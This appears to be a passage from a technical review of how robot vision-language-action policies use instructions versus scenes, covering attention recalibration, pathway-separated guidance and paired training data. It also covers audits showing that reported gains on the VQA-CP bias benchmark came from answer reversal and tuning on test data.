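In most of their tests, Zhan and colleagues changed the instruction and counted a trial as successful if the robot completed the original LIBERO task. The table compares the success rates, in percent, of ordinary π0.5 and the version with run-time steering but no training on paraphrases.

| Instruction | π0.5 | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.2 | 96.7 |
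| Four in five words masked | 55.5 | 71.1 |
| "Do something" | 46.9 | 69.1 |
| Empty | 50.1 | 70.5 |

The increase with an empty instruction can't come from the formula. When $\ell$ is empty, the two scores in the brackets are identical, so their difference is zero whatever $\gamma$ is. The ablation results are consistent with this: success with an empty instruction stayed between 68.8% and 70.5% as $\gamma$ went from 1.05 to 3. The gain more likely comes from a difference in fine-tuning.

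The gain is also probably not an improvement, because a policy that completes the usual task without an instruction is relying on the scene shortcut. In LIBERO-Object, the version with steering did this in 99.4% of trials, compared with 51.8% for ordinary π0.5. In LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't identify the task, both succeeded about 11% of the time. The version with steering completed the usual task more often in Zhan and colleagues' results, although they write that their method may make a robot hesitate when told to "do something".

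In a test more relevant to instruction following, they removed two tasks from the LIBERO-Goal training set and then adapted the policy to them with a few demonstrations. Averaged over 10, 100 and 1,000 training steps, the ordinary policy succeeded 49.7% of the time, compared with 48.0% with steering and 55.7% with training on paraphrases but no steering.

The complete method did better in an outside test. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* reports that the method succeeded in 37.1% of LIBERO-PRO trials with a changed task, against 29.6% for π0.5. The complete method also includes additional training, so this result doesn't show how much the run-time correction contributes.

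### Changing attention instead of the movement

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, intervene inside the network. In a transformer, attention weights determine how much each token draws on the others. Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a lot of attention regardless of whether they are useful. Instruction-Guided Attention Recalibration (IGAR) has three steps:

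1. It identifies sinks by looking for unusually large values in the network's activations.
2. It selects the parts of the attention mechanism that draw on the image but don't give most of that attention to image sinks.
3. In those parts, it reduces the attention on text sinks to 60% of its original value and divides the remainder among the other text tokens, in proportion to the attention they already receive.

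If the image receives 80% of the attention, a text sink 10% and the other words 10%, IGAR's redistribution step lowers the sink to 6%, raises the other words to 14% and leaves the image at 80%. The paper presents IGAR as a correction for attention dominated by vision, but this step only moves attention within the text.

To test IGAR, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues wrote instructions that contradict the scene, such as "pick up the white bowl" when the only bowls are black. Unlike the counterfactual instructions in LIBERO-CF, these can't be carried out, so the robot should not complete the original task. The table shows how often it still completed the original task in LIBERO-Goal, averaged over four kinds of contradiction, and how often it succeeded with ordinary instructions across three LIBERO suites, in percent.

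| Policy | Contradictory, without IGAR | Contradictory, with IGAR | Ordinary, without IGAR | Ordinary, with IGAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2 | 64.8 | 98.0 | 98.5 |
| π0.5 | 93.0 | 90.4 | 97.8 | 96.3 |
| π0 | 84.8 | 42.3 | 97.1 | 96.7 |

IGAR had a large effect on OpenVLA-OFT without reducing its ordinary success, so it didn't simply damage the policy. It had little effect on π0.5. The largest drop was for π0, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used a different, contrastive procedure on that model, so the result isn't evidence that redistributing attention works.

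Failing the task is also weak evidence that the policy understood the instruction, because a network that fails on any unusual phrase would score well too. On a physical arm, π0 with IGAR hovered or closed its gripper on nothing when an instruction contradicted the scene. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues interpret this as the policy detecting the inconsistency, but an empty grasp could equally come from a disrupted movement. Some of the contradictions are also debatable, since a person asked to put a bowl "on the black plate" might reasonably use the only plate on the table, whatever its colour. The experiments don't include a feasible instruction for another object, which would test whether the added attention helps the robot find the right target.

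## Robots that follow the words but not the image

The run-time corrections described so far mostly try to increase the instruction's influence. That helps only if the policy uses the instruction to find the object in the current image. A policy with an instruction shortcut responds to "pick up the alphabet soup" by reaching for the spot where the soup stood in training. This fault resembles the language prior in VQA more closely than the scene shortcut does, because the words trigger a learned response and the image doesn't change it.

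Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, describe the training condition that allows this. With $T$ for the task,

$$H(T \mid \ell) \approx 0, \qquad H(T \mid v) \approx 0.$$

The instruction alone identifies the task, and so does the image, except in LIBERO-Goal. Demonstrations of the same task also follow similar paths. A policy can therefore produce the same movement in training by finding the named object, recalling its location from the instruction, or recalling its location from the scene, and the loss can't distinguish between these methods.

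### Moving the object or changing the request

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) alters familiar tasks in several ways, two of which can distinguish policies that ignore the image from those that ignore the instruction. The position change moves the objects, and the task change requests a different object or action. Policies that had exceeded 90% on ordinary LIBERO nearly collapsed on both. π0.5 did best after the position change, with 38% on LIBERO-Goal, where OpenVLA and π0 scored zero.

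Zhou and colleagues also give examples of the failures, though without trial counts. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, the robot responded to "pick up the salad dressing" by picking up the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, the gripper closed on air at the bottle's usual place. They attribute this to memorisation, but neither example shows which input triggered the memory, since the instruction and the rest of the scene were both familiar. In a third example, the robot made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters, which suggests that the scene was the trigger.

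The released code for the task change also had a fault. Chen and colleagues report that it gave the policy the original instruction but scored the robot on the new task. After they corrected this, π0.5 scored 26% on changed tasks, averaged over the four suites. In *APT*, Xu and colleagues reported 1% for π0.5 on the same kind of test, and the faulty code may explain the difference. If so, the 21% they reported for LangForce is no improvement over π0.5. The fault doesn't affect the position change. A successor, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), adds interventions while the robot is running.

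### Six policies, two faults

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of change on five LIBERO-Object tasks. In the first test, they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction. In the second, they kept the scene and gave the training instruction for another object in it. They recorded where the gripper first closed and counted a reach if it closed on the requested object. This measure is stricter than the grounding rate, which counts any touch.

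The place where the gripper should close depends on what guides the arm:

| Guide | Object moved, same instruction | Same scene, another object requested |
|---|---|---|
| Scene shortcut | The object's old place | The place of the scene's original task |
| Instruction shortcut | The object's old place | The training place of the newly requested object |
| Grounding in the image | The moved object | The newly requested object, where it stands now |

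Moving the object shows that a shortcut exists but not which one, so the second test is needed to identify it. Zhang and colleagues chose scenes and requests for which that test's three predicted places differ.

They tested the four policies already described, plus TurboVLA, a small model built for speed, and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs its movements as a sequence of tokens. The percentages are based on 100 trials per test for OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA, and 200 for the others.

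| Policy | Object moved: reached it | New request: went to the original task's place | New request: went to the requested object's training place |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 0 | 83.5 | 15 |
| π0-FAST | 0 | 1.5 | 95.5 |
| π0 | 0 | 0 | 98.5 |
| π0.5 | 21 | 18 | 78.5 |

The first three policies mostly followed the scene. The π policies responded to the new instruction but went to a remembered place where another object now stood. Only π0.5 reached the newly requested object, in 2 of 200 trials. All three π policies would have passed an instruction-following test that checked only whether the movement changed with the words.

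Architecture may not explain the split, since the policies were trained on different data. The versions of OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA compared here learned only from LIBERO-Object, where the task can be identified from the scene alone, while the π policies learned from all four suites, including LIBERO-Goal. But a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites doesn't seem to use the words in LIBERO-Object scenes either. In one LIBERO-PRO task whose instruction names the alphabet soup, all three π policies reached the can in every trial, but this version never did.

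*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes another policy that followed the scene when told to put a named fruit on a plate. When the instruction named a different fruit, the robot still reached for the original one in all 10 trials. When the fruit moved, the robot grasped it in 3 of 18 trials.

#### What the image still does

A robot that takes the instruction shortcut still uses its camera. Chen and colleagues swapped two objects in LIBERO-Object, then moved the object now in the usual pickup place by 10 cm. In all nine trials, π0.5 adjusted to the shift but picked up the wrong object. The robot apparently uses the words to select a familiar movement and the camera images to fine-tune it, whereas a VQA model that answers "yellow" has no comparable second step.

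The same paper has the best evidence that words in an instruction can trigger a whole task from training. Chen and colleagues changed instructions or scenes in 381 trials with π0.5, and a person compared each movement with the demonstrations. The robot did the original task in 52% of trials, another task from training in 15%, and at least approximately what the new situation required in 27%. When they changed several parts of an instruction at once in LIBERO-Goal, the robot did another trained task in 21 of 30 trials, whereas a policy that ignored language would have done the original one. The percentages depend on which changes the experimenters chose, so they don't estimate how often each fault occurs in general. GR00T N1.7 also did mostly familiar tasks in the same trials, so the fault isn't confined to the π family.

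### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

π0.5 was the only policy that sometimes reached a moved object, so Zhang and colleagues looked at whether it could locate objects by name. They measured how much attention the tokens of an object's name paid to each part of the main camera image. For nine moved objects, π0.5's attention on the object averaged 6.4 times the level for the whole image. In the four other policies they measured, it was between 0.8 and 1.5 times that level. The difference between π0 and π0.5 was already there before LIBERO fine-tuning, although both started from PaliGemma, which locates the moved objects well.

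The arm controlled by π0.5 still went to the old place in most trials, hence the title *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. Attention alone doesn't show whether the location affects the movement, so the experimenters blocked parts of the network's attention to find out.

In π0.5, the instruction can influence the movement through two pathways. In the grounding pathway, image tokens draw on the instruction, and action tokens then draw on those image tokens. In the direct pathway, action tokens draw on the instruction directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked one or both pathways in 200 trials with moved objects.

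| Pathway blocked | Reached the moved object | Closed at its old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The reach counts in this table exclude two of the five tasks. In those two, the moved object stood where the robot had learned to pick up other things, so a reach there could be luck. This is why the robot could complete 81 tasks with only 64 counted reaches. With those two tasks included, blocking the direct pathway raised reaches from 43 to 104.

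The location of the object therefore does affect the movement, but the direct pathway counteracts this effect. General damage is unlikely to explain the drop from 29 to 0, because when the trials were repeated with the objects in their usual places, the robot still reached them in 213 of 250 trials with the grounding pathway blocked. With the direct pathway blocked, it reached them in 249, so in familiar scenes the policy hardly needs the pathway that causes the errors.

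Zhang and colleagues also tested what the direct pathway carries. In the task of picking up the orange juice, they gave the action tokens the instruction for a second object, while the image tokens still received the correct one. The gripper closed where the second object had been in training in 16 of 50 trials, but never when both pathways received the correct instruction. When the image tokens received no instruction, it closed there in all 50 trials.

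The separation isn't perfect, because the instruction tokens already contain information from the image by the time the action tokens use them, and the image alone can also steer the arm towards a familiar place. In π0, blocking the direct pathway produced no reaches at all. The model's attention doesn't follow the moved object, so without the shortcut, nothing guides the arm to it.

### Guidance for each pathway

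Counterfactual action guidance amplifies the whole difference between the predictions with and without an instruction, which includes the effects of both pathways even when they disagree. Suppose the requested can has moved from 6 cm left of the gripper to 6 cm right of it. Without an instruction, the arm would stay where it is. With one, the grounding pathway moves it 1 cm right and the direct pathway moves it 4 cm left, so the ordinary policy moves it 3 cm left (−3 cm). Guidance with $w = 1.5$ gives $1.5 \times (-3) = -4.5$ cm, which brings the arm closer to the can's old position.

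Pathway-separated guidance (PSG) estimates the two effects separately. With $v$ now standing for the flow-matching vector field of π0.5,

$$v_g = v - v[I \nrightarrow N], \qquad v_d = v - v[A \nrightarrow \ell],$$

$$\tilde{v} = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d.$$

Here $v[X \nrightarrow Y]$ is the prediction when tokens $X$ can't draw on tokens $Y$. $I$ is the main camera's image tokens, $N$ the object names in the instruction, $A$ the action tokens and $\ell$ the whole instruction. Zhang and colleagues use $a = 5$ and $b = 1$, which amplifies the grounding effect and removes the direct one. If the effects in the example are additive, the result is $-3 + 5 \times 1 - (-4) = +6$ cm, which is exactly at the can because the example's numbers were chosen to come out even. The method needs no training and no object coordinates, but it takes about 0.25 seconds per chunk, compared with roughly 0.16 for the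 ordinary policy.

The table compares π0.5 with and without each kind of guidance, in percent. Guidance on the whole instruction is the training-free variant with $w = 1.5$.

| Test | Measure | π0.5 | Whole instruction | PSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved objects, LIBERO-Object | Reach | 22.0 | 26.6 | 52.6 |
| | Success | 16.6 | 16.4 | 40.8 |
| Moved objects, three suites | Reach | 62.6 | 61.1 | 76.5 |
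| | Success | 31.7 | 29.6 | 44.7 |
| Changed task, three suites | Reach | 44.6 | 47.7 | 50.4 |
| | Success | 29.6 | 32.1 | 34.3 |
| LIBERO-CF, three suites | Reach | 17.7 | 24.7 | 30.9 |
| | Success | 12.3 | 17.9 | 18.2 |
| Ordinary LIBERO | Success | 96.7 | 87.7 | 95.2 |

Whole-instruction guidance had opposite effects for different objects. It raised reaches for the moved orange juice from 14 to 47 of 50, but lowered them for the alphabet soup from 21 to 5. In most of the failed soup trials, the robot ended at the butter, which stood in the soup's old place. This fits the explanation that guidance strengthens whichever pathway already dominates.

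PSG's advantage is largest when objects move. On LIBERO-CF, where the objects stay put and the instruction changes, it completed hardly more tasks than whole-instruction guidance. Nearly all of its gain on LIBERO-Object comes from five of the ten objects, including the milk, which the robot reached 46 times in 50 trials, up from 0. The robot still never reached the barbecue sauce, ketchup or salad dressing. For the barbecue sauce, attention from the name didn't single out the bottle, so PSG had no useful grounding effect to amplify.

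Zhang and colleagues chose the two weights using tasks and starting positions that partly overlap with the test. Without the overlapping trials, success on LIBERO-Object still doubled, from 13.9% to 28.2%, though the gain was smaller than with all trials included. Success also remained low for LIBERO-Goal objects more than 30 cm from their old places, rising only from 6% to 13% even though the reach rate rose from 24% to 50%. All these results come from simulation.

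With residual steering, the robot reached 78.8% of the moved objects in LIBERO-Object and completed 54.8% of the tasks, more than with PSG. The run-time formula for residual steering also treats the instruction as a whole, so a correction of this kind doesn't necessarily fail on moved objects. However, the method's additional training may have weakened the shortcut before any guidance began.

### One instruction in several scenes

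Changing the training data can also weaken the instruction shortcut. The balanced robot data described earlier mostly keep the scene and vary the instruction. Chen and colleagues keep the instruction and change the scene so that it requires a different movement, much as the pairs in VQA v2 keep the question and change the photograph. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues cite a paper whose title mentions VQA, so they don't draw this parallel themselves.

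To make the second example, a program mirrors or shifts the scene, transforms the arm's recorded path to match, and replays it in the simulator, keeping only the replays that succeed. Training on these examples and the originals, with both halves of each pair in the same update, raised π0.5's success with moved objects from 36% to 59%, averaged over the four suites. Most of the gain came from the added data, because success was already 56% without the pairing. On changed tasks, the complete method raised success only from 21% to 28%, as expected, since the new data contain no new requests.

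The two scenes in a pair must also look different, as one failed attempt showed. When the program mirrored the LIBERO-Object scenes from front to back, the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The same instruction now went with two movements, and the policy had little basis for choosing between them. Mirroring from left to right or adding a shift solved this.

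Chen and colleagues also tested the idea on a physical arm, with 400 demonstrations for each policy. A policy trained on repetitions in a single layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. A policy trained on demonstrations spread over four layouts succeeded in 30, and pairing the examples in training raised this to 35.

### Why one policy can seem to follow different inputs

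In the simulations of Gerigk and colleagues, SmolVLA never took the viewpoint shortcut, while π0 and π0.5 followed the viewpoint in nearly every crossed trial. Here, SmolVLA mostly followed the scene, while π0 and π0.5 followed the instruction. The results are compatible because the visual cue was the camera angle in the simulations and the arrangement of the groceries here. A policy can be insensitive to camera angle and still rely on how the groceries are arranged.

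The training data also differed between the two studies. In Gerigk and colleagues' data, the viewpoint alone identified the task, so π0 did not need the instructions. The version of π0 that Zhang and colleagues tested had also learned from LIBERO-Goal, where it did need them. The tendency to follow the scene therefore seems to depend on the policy, its training data and the particular cue, but neither study varies these factors one at a time.

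The viewpoint test also can't detect an instruction shortcut. Each instruction keeps the object positions it had in training, so a policy that recalled the position from the words would still go to the right bowl. SmolVLA's clean result on this test is therefore not evidence that it could find a bowl that had moved.

π0.5 presents a different puzzle, since it keeps about half of its success on LIBERO without any instruction but changes its target when the instruction changes. The masking experiment helps to explain this. With both pathways blocked, no instruction could influence the arm, and the gripper still closed at one of the two places used in training in 160 of 200 trials. The image alone thus supplies a default. In a familiar scene the instruction points to the same place as the default, and when the two disagree, the instruction usually wins.

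This seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues, who found that π0.5 usually headed for the original object in LIBERO-Object when the instruction named another one. But the ten target objects in LIBERO-Object share only two training places. If the named object and the original one have the same training place, a policy that recalls the place from the words goes to the original object and appears to have ignored the instruction. Some of the errors that Jiang and colleagues, and Fang and colleagues in CF-Object, attributed to the scene may therefore be instruction shortcuts. It is unclear how many, because Zhang and colleagues tested only five pairs of scene and request, chosen so that the two objects had different training places.

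## Whether the reported gains were real

A higher score on a shifted test doesn't always mean that a model makes better use of the input it previously neglected. VQA researchers learned this in 2020, after several groups had reported gains on VQA-CP, the re-sorted dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found three faults in how researchers were using the dataset. Their survey included Teney's own earlier methods.

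### Three faults in the use of VQA-CP

Most methods relied, openly or not, on the way VQA-CP sorts its answers. For a given opening, answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test and the other way round, so the two distributions are roughly inverse. Suppose that people answered the training questions beginning "Is there a" with "no" 90% of the time and "yes" 10% of the time, and that the right answer to every test question with this opening is "yes". A program that weights each answer by 1 divided by its training frequency then says "yes" with probability

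$$\frac{1/0.1}{1/0.1 + 1/0.9} = 0.9,$$

so it gets 90% of the test questions right without a photograph. If it copied the training frequencies, it would get 10%. A method doesn't have to contain this formula to profit from the reversal. Any change that pushes a model away from the answers it learned to expect can raise the score, even if the model uses the image no more than before.

Researchers also tuned their methods on the test questions, because VQA-CP has no official validation set. Suppose a method has a weight that controls how strongly it discourages the usual answer. With a weight of zero, the model gets 40% of the yes/no test questions right. With a large weight, it reverses most of its answers and gets 80%. A researcher who compares weights on the test set will choose the large one, even without intending to exploit the reversal. On questions held out from the training set, a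 weight of zero would score higher.

Researchers usually checked accuracy on ordinary questions by training a new copy of the model on VQA v2 and testing it there. This check missed the harm done by methods that reverse common answers. The balanced pairs in VQA v2 keep "yes" and "no" about equally common, so the new copy has little to reverse, but the copy trained on VQA-CP would fail on questions whose usual answer is correct. Teney and colleagues instead held out 8,000 questions from the VQA-CP training set and tested the same trained model on those and on the VQA-CP test questions.

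### Guessing without the photograph

To show how far these faults could inflate a score, they wrote three baselines of no practical use:

- Random guessing recognises the opening words of a question and draws an answer at the frequency it had in training.
- Inverted guessing weights each answer by 1 divided by that frequency.
- The masked baseline is an ordinary trained UpDn model that discards its highest-scoring answer and gives its second choice.

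They also trained UpDn with a random-image term, weighted by $\lambda$, that has the same form as Zhu and colleagues' term for mismatched photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last column comes from copies retrained on VQA v2.

| Method | VQA-CP v2 test, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | Held-out questions, all | VQA v2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 37.62 | 31.98 |
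| Inverted guessing | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 24.35 | 27.52 |
| UpDn | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 64.73 | 59.93 |
| UpDn, top answer masked | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 30.90 | 31.84 |
| UpDn, random images, $\lambda = 5$ | 51.15 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 | 59.28 | 59.22 |
| UpDn, random images, $\lambda = 12$ | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 54.24 | 57.24 |

Inverted guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no questions, where the best published score was 72.8%, and on number questions, where the best was 31.1%. It failed almost completely on the remaining questions because a guess among more than a thousand answers is rarely right.

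The masked baseline scores 82% on yes/no questions, which is too high to come from swapping the answers of the UpDn model in the row above. Swapping the answers of a model that is right 43% of the time should give a little over 57%. Following common practice, Teney and colleagues reported each model at the point in training where it did best on the test, so the masked version probably comes from an early stage, when the network mostly repeats the prior. In that case, the baseline's own score also shows the effect of choosing that point using test data.

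The last two columns show how retraining hides the reversal. With $\lambda = 12$, the random-image term lowered accuracy on the held-out questions by 10.5 points, but the retrained copy lost only 2.7 points on VQA v2. The choice of $\lambda$ also depends on the score used. The overall test score was highest with $\lambda = 12$, but the model with $\lambda = 5$ did better on "other" questions and on held-out ones.

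A high overall score is weak evidence that a method has reduced the language prior. Teney and colleagues note that a simple classifier can identify a question's answer type more than 99% of the time. Someone could therefore send yes/no and number questions to the inverted guesser and the rest to the ordinary UpDn model. Given the mix of question types that the table implies, this combination would score about 56%, higher than any method in their comparison, without any attempt to reduce the language prior.

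They recommend judging methods on "other" questions, which are much harder to guess. On these questions, Ramakrishnan and colleagues' adversary lowered UpDn's score by more than 10 points, RUBi left its base model's score unchanged, and CF-VQA raised it by 2.4 points. When Teney and colleagues trained UpDn on "other" questions alone, the random-image term raised its test score from 46.0% to 48.0% at best and lowered its held-out score from 59.1% to 56.9%. Unshuffling, one of Teney's methods, raised the test score by 4.7 points and lowered the held-out score by only 0.8, although it works best when given the question openings that VQA-CP uses for sorting. So some methods probably did improve generalisation, but by a few points rather than the 10 or more often reported.

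### Training a model to look at the right region

Some methods tried to show the model where to look, rather than only discouraging the usual answer. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee et al., 2019) used maps of human attention. The maps came from people who were given a blurred photograph and a question, and who sharpened parts of the photograph until they could answer. Such maps existed for about 6% of the dataset.

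HINT first measures how much each of UpDn's detected regions $r$ matters to the network, by adding up the gradients of the correct answer's score $o$ with respect to the region's features $P_i^r$:

$$\alpha_r = \sum_i \frac{\partial o}{\partial P_i^r}.$$

It then compares the network's ranking of the regions with the human one and trains on

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(r', r) \in \mathcal{S}} \lvert \alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r \rvert + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}},$$

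where $\mathcal{S}$ contains every pair in which people ranked $r$ higher but the network ranked $r'$ higher. If people look at the bananas and the network's answer depends more on the fruit stand, the first term is positive. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss on the answers.

HINT raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 39.5% to 46.7%, and on VQA v2 from 62.9% to 63.4%. Training the model's attention weights, instead of its gradients, to match the human maps left VQA-CP accuracy at 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that later layers can ignore a region the model attends to. They also report that the rank correlation between the network's importance scores and the human ones rose from −0.09 to 0.18, which is still weak. Most of the gain on VQA-CP came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose by 22 points, compared with 3 points on "other" questions.

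*Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) introduced SCR, which adds a penalty for wrong answers. In the paper's example, a model asked "What is the man eating?" answers "hot dog", the more common answer in training, even though its prediction depends on the region with a banana. SCR finds the important object to which the correct answer is most sensitive. If the model ranks a wrong answer above the correct one, SCR penalises the wrong answer for being more sensitive to that object than the correct answer is.

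SCR scored 49.2% on VQA-CP v2 with human attention maps and 49.5% with written explanations. It scored 48.5% when it took the important objects from the nouns in the question and answer, with no human explanation. Wu and Mooney present this as an advantage because it saves annotation, but it also suggests that the human guidance contributed little. They compared different weights for both added losses on the VQA-CP test data, but this can't explain much of the gain because scores varied by only about a point across the weights they tried.

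### Random regions work as well

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the gains came from looking at the right region. They retrained HINT and SCR with deliberately wrong guidance. For the irrelevant regions, they replaced each human importance score $s$ with $1 - s$, so the least important parts of the photograph were scored as the most important. For the random regions, they drew the scores at random, either once or again for each pass through the data. The figures are average accuracies over five runs, in percent.

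| Regions marked as important | HINT, VQA-CP v2 | SCR, VQA-CP v2 | HINT, VQA v2 | SCR, VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

Wrong guidance raised VQA-CP accuracy by 8 or 9 points, just as human guidance did. None of the differences between versions of the same method was statistically significant. That doesn't prove the versions are equal, but the differences were at most 0.2 points. The versions also tended to get the same questions right. HINT with human guidance and HINT with irrelevant or random guidance were either both right or both wrong on 90% to 92% of questions.

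Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods work by disrupting what the model has learned from its training data, which makes it forget the language prior. To test this explanation, they dropped the regions altogether and added a term that always trains the model to give every answer a score of zero:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{BCE}(P, A) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(P, \mathbf{0}).$$

BCE is the binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of error. $P$ is the vector of predicted scores, $A$ is the vector of correct scores, and $\lambda = 1$. The added term penalises the model even when its answer is right. Applying the term to a fixed 1% of the training data gave 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CP v2, about the same as HINT or SCR. Accuracy fell from 84% to 78% on the VQA-CP training questions, and from 64.4% to 62.6% on VQA v2.

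Teney and colleagues suspected another leak. The questions with human attention maps aren't a random sample, and their answers are distributed more like the test set's than the full training set's are. Fine-tuning on these questions could therefore improve test accuracy regardless of which image regions the method marks. This leak could contribute to HINT's gain, but it isn't needed to explain the gain, because the zero-score penalty achieves a similar one without the maps.

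HINT's small improvement on VQA v2 also depended on which questions were used for training. Selvaraju and colleagues trained on all the VQA v2 questions, including those without human attention maps. When Shrestha and colleagues used only the questions with maps, as with VQA-CP, accuracy fell steadily during training.

HINT and SCR based more of their correct answers on relevant image regions with human guidance than with wrong guidance. Even so, the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant in only 30% of cases for HINT and 20% for SCR.

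Reich and Schultz (*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, 2024) in effect reply that methods like HINT assume the relevant object appears among the regions the model receives. Object detectors often miss the object or describe it wrongly, and then guidance can't direct the model to it. When Reich and Schultz corrected for this, the methods were much more effective. This supports the idea of visual guidance, but it doesn't show that guidance toward relevant regions produced the original gains, because HINT and SCR achieved those gains with the imperfect regions, and random guidance achieved them too.

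### Shortcuts that combine words and objects

VQA-CP changes only the link between a question's opening and its answer. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, looked for shortcuts that also use the image. In the VQA v2 training set, the answer is "tennis" for 98% of the questions that contain "what" and "sport" and come with an image of a racket. A model that learns to answer "tennis" in these cases is using the image, so a question-only baseline can't detect the shortcut. But the shortcut gives the wrong answer to "What sport field is in the background?" if the field behind the tennis player is for soccer.

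To find such rules, a program listed the words in each question and the objects that a detector found in the photograph, then searched for combinations that occurred at least about eight times in training and had the same answer at least 30% of the time. It found about 1.1 million rules, about 90% of which combine words and objects. Dancette and colleagues applied the rules to the VQA v2 validation questions. Their test, VQA-CE (VQA-CounterExamples), consists of the 63,298 questions for which every matching rule gives a wrong answer. The table shows how methods that had improved UpDn on VQA-CP affected its results on VQA-CE, in percent.

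| Method | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2, all | VQA-CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.74 | 63.52 | 33.91 |
| RUBi | 44.23 | 61.88 | 32.25 |
| Zero-score penalty | 48.50 | 62.96 | 33.26 |
| Learned-Mixin with penalty | 52.05 | 61.15 | 34.26 |
| Random-image term | 55.37 | 63.34 | 34.41 |
| Learned-Mixin with penalty and generated counterexamples | 58.95 | 53.55 | 34.36 |

The largest gain on VQA-CE was half a point, from a method that gained almost 16 points on VQA-CP. The method with the highest VQA-CP score lost 10 points on the full VQA v2 validation set. Each method's VQA-CE and full validation scores come from the same trained model, so retraining between the two tests can't have hidden a loss.

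The VQA-CP gains could still be real despite this result. The models had trained on VQA v2, where balancing has already weakened the language prior, and most of the methods target only that prior. UpDn's 30-point drop between the full set and VQA-CE may also overstate its reliance on shortcuts, because questions that go against every common pattern are probably harder for other reasons too. The comparison between methods on the same questions is more reliable, and it shows that reducing one known shortcut did little to reduce the others.

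ViLBERT, a model pretrained on a large collection of captioned images, scored 39.2% on VQA-CE and 67.8% on the full set, better than UpDn on both. Broader pretraining helped more than any of the specialised methods, though ViLBERT also has a different architecture. Large vision-language models are pretrained much more broadly still, but this did not immediately remove the problem. On ViLP, a 2025 benchmark of language priors, GPT-4o scored 66.17%, while people were almost perfect. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score does not show how strongly the models of late 2026 depend on language priors.

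### The same questions for robot methods

The robot studies face similar risks, although neither Gerigk and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues mention the audit of VQA-CP in their reviews of earlier work.

The reversal is easiest to see in a crossed-cue test with two tasks. Suppose a brown background always accompanied the left target in training, and a white background always accompanied the right target. In the crossed trials, the instruction names the right target when the background is brown and the left target when it is white. A policy that learned to do the opposite of what the background suggests would succeed in every crossed trial without using the instruction, just as inverted guessing succeeds on VQA-CP.

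Results on familiar combinations can rule this out. Let $p$ be how often a policy attempts the task that went with the cue in training. If the policy ignores the instruction, $p$ is the same for familiar and crossed trials with similar images, so

$$\text{familiar success} \le p, \qquad \text{crossed success} \le 1 - p.$$

In crossed trials, $p$ is the shortcut rate. A familiar success rate well above that rate therefore shows that the instruction affects the choice.

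Most of the results for task scrubbing pass this check. In the RoboTwin simulator, π0 had a shortcut rate of 0% after scrubbing and succeeded in 85% of familiar trials. On the physical robot with both cues, SmolVLA's figures were 0% and 97.5%. The result for π0.5 in RoboTwin is less clear. It completed the instructed task in 39% of crossed trials and attempted the wrong one in another 39%, as a policy choosing at random might. Its success rate in familiar trials was higher, at 57%, but the standard deviation over three runs was 18 points, so the higher rate is weak evidence that it used the instruction.

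The check works less well for the viewpoint test in LIBERO, where each task also keeps its own arrangement of objects. A policy might recognise the task from that arrangement at any camera angle and succeed in both kinds of trial without using the instruction.

LIBERO-CF has a milder form of the same weakness. It never includes the familiar instruction, so a robot isn't penalized for avoiding the familiar object. With three objects on the table, a robot that avoided the familiar one and chose at random between the other two would pick the named object half the time. But Fang and colleagues included the familiar instruction in their physical scenes. In two of these scenes, the robot with guidance went for the named object in every trial, even when that was the familiar one, so it can't simply have been avoiding the familiar object.

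#### Tuning and familiar tasks

The other two faults concern how researchers chose a method's settings and whether they measured familiar tasks with the same policy.

| Method and setting | Basis for the choice | Familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task scrubbing, $w$ | Crossed trials, one training run | Same policy |
| Counterfactual action guidance, $w$ | Best manipulation results, apparently on LIBERO-CF | Same policy on the physical robot |
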